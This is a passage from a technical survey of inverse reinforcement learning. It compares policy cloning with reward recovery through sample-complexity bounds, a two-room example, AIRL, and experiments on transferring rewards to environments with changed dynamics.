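Belomestny and colleagues instead clone the policy first, then compute the least-squares representative of the compatible rewards. Their data are one long recording in which neighbouring steps resemble each other, so its effective size is the number of steps divided by the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting point takes to stop affecting later steps.

If the observer knows P and the expert's long-run distribution over states and actions, most of the difficulty is in cloning the policy, and converting it into a reward adds little error. The bound on the squared reward error is the policy's error bound multiplied by about λ²(log(1/α) + 2), where α is the smallest probability that any candidate policy gives to an action. For α = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the factor is about 11.

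That step can be hard when states are continuous. If a state has m coordinates and the expert's action-values are smooth to degree k (roughly the number of derivatives they have), the squared reward error falls with the amount of data n like n^{−2k/(2k+m)}. With k = 2, reducing this error tenfold takes 100 times as much data for four coordinates and 100,000 times as much for 16. The policy's error falls at the same rate. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, even when the observer already knows the shaping part of the reward.

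Errors in P are again more serious. When an approximation replaces the true dynamics, the bound on the reward's error multiplies the error in P by 2γ/(1−γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 198 for γ = 0.99. Belomestny and colleagues give an algorithm that handles unknown dynamics using only the recording, and they bound this error separately from the policy's error.

### Which comparisons are fair

For the task with 1,000 states, five actions and 100 steps, and an allowed error of 5, the cloning guarantee requires 372,000 recordings. Zhao and colleagues' general offline bound, with C* = 1, all possible value tables, and constants and logarithms left out, comes to 4 trillion episodes. Their lower bound comes to 2 million. The cloning guarantee limits how much reward the learner loses, while the other two numbers concern the accuracy of a whole family of rewards, so dividing either of them by the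 cloning figure doesn't show how much more data IRL needs.

The exponents are no easier to compare. The table shows how the required data grow as the permitted error ε shrinks.

| Result | What must have an error below ε | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues, deterministic expert | lost reward, averaged over sets of recordings | 1/ε |
| Foster and colleagues, random expert | lost reward from one set of recordings | 1/ε² |
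| Zhao and colleagues | values under every reward in the mapping | 1/ε² |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | KL divergence from the expert's trajectories | 1/ε |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | weighted error in the reward's weights | 1/ε² |

The last two rows come from the same theorem and algorithm. The exponent changes from 1 to 2 because the theorem bounds the squared error in the weights, so an error of ε requires a bound of ε². Imitation also appears with both exponents, depending on whether the expert randomises. A larger exponent alone therefore doesn't show that IRL is harder than imitation.

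Some comparisons use the same measure on both sides. Rajaraman and colleagues compare imitation with and without knowledge of the dynamics P by the reward lost, so the √H gain comes only from knowing the dynamics. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of inverse reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning is also reasonable, because both problems use the same kind of data and the same notion of coverage.

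*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares cloning with IRL used for imitation. When transitions are deterministic and each method's class contains the expert, both methods bring the learner's trajectories close to the expert's at a rate of d/n, where d is the number of features. The method that can describe the expert with fewer features therefore needs less data. If a driver weighs five considerations but plans far ahead, a reward with five weights may describe the driver exactly, while a policy that reproduces the driving may need hundreds of parameters. Cloning needs less data when the expert follows a simple rule that no simple reward explains.

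## When a recovered reward is worth the trouble

The usual argument for IRL is that a reward still applies when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, because there is no simple way to revise it. A learner that has the reward can plan again. If the new environment has extra states, it may be enough to extend the reward to them.

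The objection to recovering a reward is that it doesn't choose actions, so the learner still has to solve an MDP to get a policy. In the expert's own environment, the result is behaviour that the learner could have copied directly. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared copying the expert with recovering a reward, first through their error bounds and then on random MDPs.

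### Copying and planning in the same environment

Suppose a classifier picks the wrong action in a share ε_c of the states that the expert visits in the long run, and no reward is larger than r_max in size. Piot and colleagues prove that the cloned policy's value is then at most

2 r_max ε_c / (1 − γ)²

below the expert's. The proof follows the expert's path and asks, at each step, how much better the expert's next action is than the clone's, if the clone takes over afterwards. The answer is zero wherever the two agree and at most 2r_max/(1 − γ) elsewhere. Adding up the discounted steps contributes the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

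SCIRL is an IRL method that builds the dynamics into a classifier's features. Its bound has the same main term plus an estimation error, so Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

This is weak evidence against IRL. The classification bound limits the loss under the expert's true reward, while the SCIRL bound limits the loss under the reward that SCIRL returned. Both bounds are also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and 1% of states misclassified, the classification bound is 200 r_max, the largest possible difference in value between any two policies.

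Piot and colleagues generated 100 random MDPs with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Each action could lead to between two and five next states. They computed an optimal expert for each MDP and recorded a single run of 50 to 500 steps, repeating this 100 times for every length. They trained a large-margin classifier and two IRL methods, SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, on these recordings. Relative entropy IRL compares the expert with random behaviour, so it also received 50 random runs of ten steps. They scored each learner by the share of the expert's value it lost, averaged over all starting states.

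Which method did best depended on the expert's reward. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the classifier did better than both IRL methods as the recordings grew longer. When at most 2% of the pairs had a reward, the IRL methods improved and the classifier did slightly worse, particularly with short recordings. When the reward depended only on the state, IRL improved further and clearly beat the classifier.

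Piot and colleagues offer a plausible but unproven explanation. If every action has its own reward, the expert chooses mostly by immediate reward, and a wrong action loses little because similar rewards are available in the next state. An IRL method also has to estimate 525 numbers for a problem with 75 states and seven actions. A state-only reward has just 75, and actions matter only because of where they lead, so one wrong action can take a cloned policy off a good path.

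Part of IRL's advantage may come from the exact transition probabilities, which both IRL methods used for planning and the classifier didn't have.

### When the transition probabilities change

Piot and colleagues then made 50 altered versions of each MDP. They kept the states that each action could lead to and changed only the probabilities. The learners still had recordings from the original MDP, but the IRL methods could plan again for the new probabilities, while the classifier kept its old policy. For comparison, they tested a perfect copy of the original expert, which is the best a cloner could achieve with unlimited demonstrations.

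With a separate reward for every state-action pair, the perfect copy lost little in the altered MDPs, and classification remained the better choice. With sparse rewards, both IRL methods lost less than the perfect copy once they had enough data. With state-only rewards, they needed less data to beat the perfect copy, and both it and the classifier did much worse than before. More demonstrations from the original MDP would not have helped a cloner here, since the perfect copy already included everything a cloner could learn from them.

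These changes were fairly mild. In the two-room example, each button has only one possible destination, so no change of this kind could swap the buttons' destinations.

### The two rooms with the wires crossed

Suppose the expert's true reward is 2 for pressing *a* in room 2 and 0 for anything else. In world P, the expert goes to room 2 and presses *a* forever. A learner watches this and then has to act in P′, where *a* moves the learner to the other room and *b* keeps it in place.

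A clone that starts in room 1 presses b, stays there and earns nothing. From room 2 it presses a once, earns 2, and is then stuck in room 1. Its values are therefore 0 and 2. A learner that knows the true reward presses a in both rooms, because it has to return to room 2 before it can earn another 2. Its values satisfy

V(2) = 2 + 0.5 V(1) and V(1) = 0.5 V(2),

so V(1) = 4/3 and V(2) = 8/3. The reward was worth having.

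But an IRL algorithm could equally well have returned −0.5 for (1,a), 0.5 for (1,b), 0.5 for (2,a) and −0.5 for (2,b). This is the reward that gives 1 to each of the expert's actions and 0 to the others, with 0.5 subtracted from every entry. It explains the expert perfectly in P. In P′, the best policy under this reward is to keep pressing the usual buttons, as the clone does, so the learner would have solved two decision problems and ended up with the cloned policy.

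A third feasible reward gives 1 for every step that begins in room 2. In P′, an agent with this reward presses a to leave room 1 and b to stay in room 2. The table gives the values of all three policies in P′, starting from room 1 and from room 2.

| What the expert really wants | Clone (b in room 1, a in room 2) | Always a | a in room 1, b in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press a in room 2 | 0 and 2 | 4/3 and 8/3 | 0 and 0 |
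| To press its usual buttons | 1 and 1 | −1/3 and 1/3 | −1 and −1 |
| To be in room 2 | 0 and 1 | 2/3 and 4/3 | 1 and 2 |

Each policy is best for one row, and nothing the deterministic expert does in P shows which row is right. A learner that guesses wrong can do worse than the clone, which doesn't guess. If the expert wants to press a in room 2 and the learner assumes the expert wants to be there, the learner earns 0 from either room, while the clone earns 2 from room 2.

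The problem is worse if the reward can also depend on the next state. In P, pressing b in room 1 always leads to room 2, so the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward for pressing b and staying in room 1. In P′, pressing b in room 1 always has that result. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of models of the expert, the data don't determine the reward well enough to guarantee the right optimal policies under any other dynamics. They reach a similar conclusion about changes in the discount factor when shaping the reward doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts.

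### Assuming that only the state matters

One response is to restrict the reward to the state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this restriction into an adversarial method, AIRL. AIRL works like GAIL but gives the classifier a particular form. Its estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

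If training succeeds and λ = 1, f equals log π_E(a|s). Because g depends only on the state, any difference in f between two actions must come from h(s′), which acts as the value function. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal log π_E by itself, and an agent that planned with it would mimic the expert. After training, the learner keeps g as the reward and discards h, which is specific to the training environment.

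For the expert that presses its usual buttons 80% of the time in P, any state-only reward that explains its behavior, including g, is 2.77 higher in room 2. AIRL would therefore send the agent to room 2 in P′ and keep it there.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and there are enough links between the states. Cao and colleagues later corrected the condition on links. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this condition through the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities.

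In random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and planning with it under new transition probabilities gave optimal performance. The version whose reward could depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new probabilities. In another test, an agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze by passing to the left of a wall, and then had to pass to the right. The agent reached the goal consistently only with state-only AIRL. With the other methods, it kept taking the old route, which was now blocked.

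Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy learned with GAIL scored −58.8 on the damaged robot. Planning with the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3, and the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. Planning with the true reward scored 315.5, so AIRL closed about half of the gap between GAIL and the true reward.

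Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task with no transfer, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,839.8, about the same as the expert's 1,811.2, but the state-only version scored only 891.9. A state-only reward can't penalize the agent for effort, for example. Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to an expert whose reward depends on its actions, and the first row of the two-room table shows how badly transfer can go in that case.

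### Choosing a reward without knowing what the expert cares about

If the learner has no grounds for such a restriction, it needs another rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe many existing methods as "best-case", because they take an arbitrary feasible reward and work well only if it happens to be the right one. A worst-case method instead minimises the policy's largest loss over all feasible rewards. An average-case method minimises the expected loss under a prior over rewards.

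Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the loss has no maximum. That limit affects which policy is chosen. If we consider only the three rewards and three policies in the table and start in room 1, cloning and always pressing *a* can each lose up to 4/3, while the remaining policy can lose up to 2. Doubling the reward for the usual buttons leaves the expert's behaviour in P unchanged but makes cloning the safest policy. If we instead double the reward for pressing *a* in room 2, always pressing *a* becomes the safest.

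Lazzati and Metelli add that the worst-case problem is generally hard to compute. Their other 2025 paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, applies the worst-case rule to the narrower task of deciding which of two policies is better. Its algorithm, Rob-ReL, has guarantees on how much data and how many iterations it needs.

Averaging is easier because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal policy for the average reward. With equal weights on the three rewards in the table, that policy is to always press a. Its average value from room 1 is 5/9, compared with 1/3 for cloning.

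The prior is hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make one policy more likely to be optimal than another before any demonstrations arrive. They bound the state values V and the shortfalls A instead of the rewards, so that every deterministic policy in the expert's environment is optimal for the same volume of rewards.

For a deterministic expert who visits every state, the average reward follows from the formula that builds feasible rewards from V and A. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero, and so does every term containing P. This leaves only the subtracted shortfall A, which is zero for the expert's action and has the same positive average for all other actions. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. For an entropy-regularised expert who can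 reach every state, the average reward is log π_E(a|s).

A cloned policy already provides these same rewards. In the two-room example, planning with the average reward in P′ produces the cloned policy. The prior treats room 2 as equally likely to be good or bad, even after the expert has gone there and stayed. That may fairly describe knowing nothing about the expert, but it discards the evidence that makes people expect rewards to transfer.

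The average reward is more useful when the recordings don't cover every state. Suppose the expert starts in room 2 of world P and never sees room 1. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm then gives each button in room 1 a reward of 1/2. In P′, pressing button a in room 2 earns 1 but takes the agent to room 1, where it presses a again to get back. A cloner has no data for room 1, so its choice of button there would be arbitrary.

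Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a 10 × 10 grid where the expert moves right for a few steps and stops. In the new environment, each directional action moves the agent the opposite way. The resulting policy closely resembles the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's original occupancy measure. Both policies direct the agent back towards the states the expert visited and repeat the expert's actions there. The main difference is that the average reward gives all visited states equal weight, however often the expert visited them. The simulations compare policies without assuming a true reward, so they don't show whether the expert would have wanted this behaviour.

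A user who knows something about the expert can choose a reward by normalisation, for example by fixing the reward of one action. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this choice as given and study how errors in the recovered reward affect planning in a new environment. The obvious procedure, estimating the reward and then planning with it, carries any fitting error directly into the new plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of this error. Errors from estimating the transition probabilities remain.

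They tested the two procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 episodes of other behaviour from the altered one. When the target policy was least random, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error of the state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but the loss in performance fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A policy depends on how actions compare within a state, so better estimates of the values may hardly change it. The normalisation in this experiment was an assumed reward for giving no treatment, and neither procedure could detect a mistake in it.

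### How different the new environment can be

The choice of reward matters less when the two environments are similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) formalise this for entropy-regularised experts in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, the optimal policy for that reward is at most ε worse than the best policy under the expert's true reward.

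They measure the difference between two environments by the angles between two subspaces of reward tables, one for each environment. Each subspace consists of the shaping terms h(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) h(s′) for that environment, which the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal. In the two-room example, setting aside constant rewards reduces each subspace to a line. With h(1) = 1 and h(2) = −1, the line for P runs through (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5) and the line for P′ through (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5). The cosine of the angle θ between them is 3/5, so θ is about 53°.

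If all the demonstrations come from one environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the loss in another is at least a term proportional to D² sin²θ, where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and θ is the largest angle between the environments. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. For P and P′, sin²θ is 0.64, but it would be about 0.00006 if the new environment were a copy of P in which each button had the other's effect 1% of the time. A reward learned in P is therefore fairly safe to use in near copies of P, but the bound guarantees little in P′.

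When the learner has demonstrations from two environments, a large angle θ between them helps, because the bound on the loss in any third environment contains the factor 1/sin²(θ/2). This factor is 5 for P and P′ but about 62,000 for P and its near copy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the learner recovers the exact negative of the true reward. The expert's actions have no effect on where it goes in one training environment and almost none in the other, so its behaviour is nearly the same under either reward. The pair passes Rolland and colleagues' rank test, but an agent using the recovered reward goes the wrong way in a third environment where actions have more effect.

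Another experiment used two experts in a gridworld, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger wind increased the angle between the two environments, and the recovered reward transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

The problem is harder when the learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics at all. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the learner is given only the share of time the expert spends in each state. It looks for a state-only reward whose softmax policy produces the same shares in its own environment. To match the expert's shares from P, a learner in P′ has to press a in room 1 and b in room 2, so it acts as though the expert wanted to be in room 2.

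Viano and colleagues compare this learner with one whose demonstrations come from its own environment. The difference in value is at most

γ r_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest sum of absolute differences between the next-state probabilities of any action in the two environments. They show that the bound is tight, so a better analysis couldn't lower it in general. With γ = 0.99, moving 1% of an action's probability from one state to another gives d = 0.02 and a bound of 198 r_max, out of a possible 200 r_max.

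To guard against such losses, they train the learner against an imaginary opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with a fixed probability and chooses the worst action for the learner. Learning to cope with this interference also prepares the policy for dynamics somewhat different from those it was trained on. In their experiments, this method performed more stably under mismatched dynamics than standard maximum-entropy IRL did. The user still has to choose the opponent's strength, which amounts to guessing the size of the mismatch.

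### Rewards and clones in unfamiliar environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares these approaches. Each learner received 100 expert demonstrations in random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Some learners saw the expert in only one environment, while others could use ten. All were tested in 1,000 new environments, and the table gives the worst loss over these, multiplied by 100. In one experiment the ten training environments were about equally different from each other, and in the other some were much more alike than others.

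| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, whereas IRL beat even a perfect copy in the experiments of Piot and colleagues. The two results were obtained under different conditions. Piot and colleagues' IRL methods won when the true reward was sparse or depended only on the state, and their altered MDPs kept the same possible next states. In the first result, the reward could depend on the action as well as the state, the new environments could differ more, and the score was the worst loss instead of the average.

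Recovered rewards did much better when the learner saw the expert in several environments. Some of that gain comes from the variety of the data rather than from learning a reward. Robust imitation, which learns a single policy for all environments without inferring a reward, reduced the loss from 15.05 to 4.91 in the evenly different case. In the unevenly different case, only IRL with deliberately chosen environments did much better than cloning. When all ten training environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well on them.

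The most informative environment may be one where the expert can't reach any goal. In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with up to three goals, and it often picked mazes with every goal walled off. An entropy-regularised expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. When the learner chose its mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as it did with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn.
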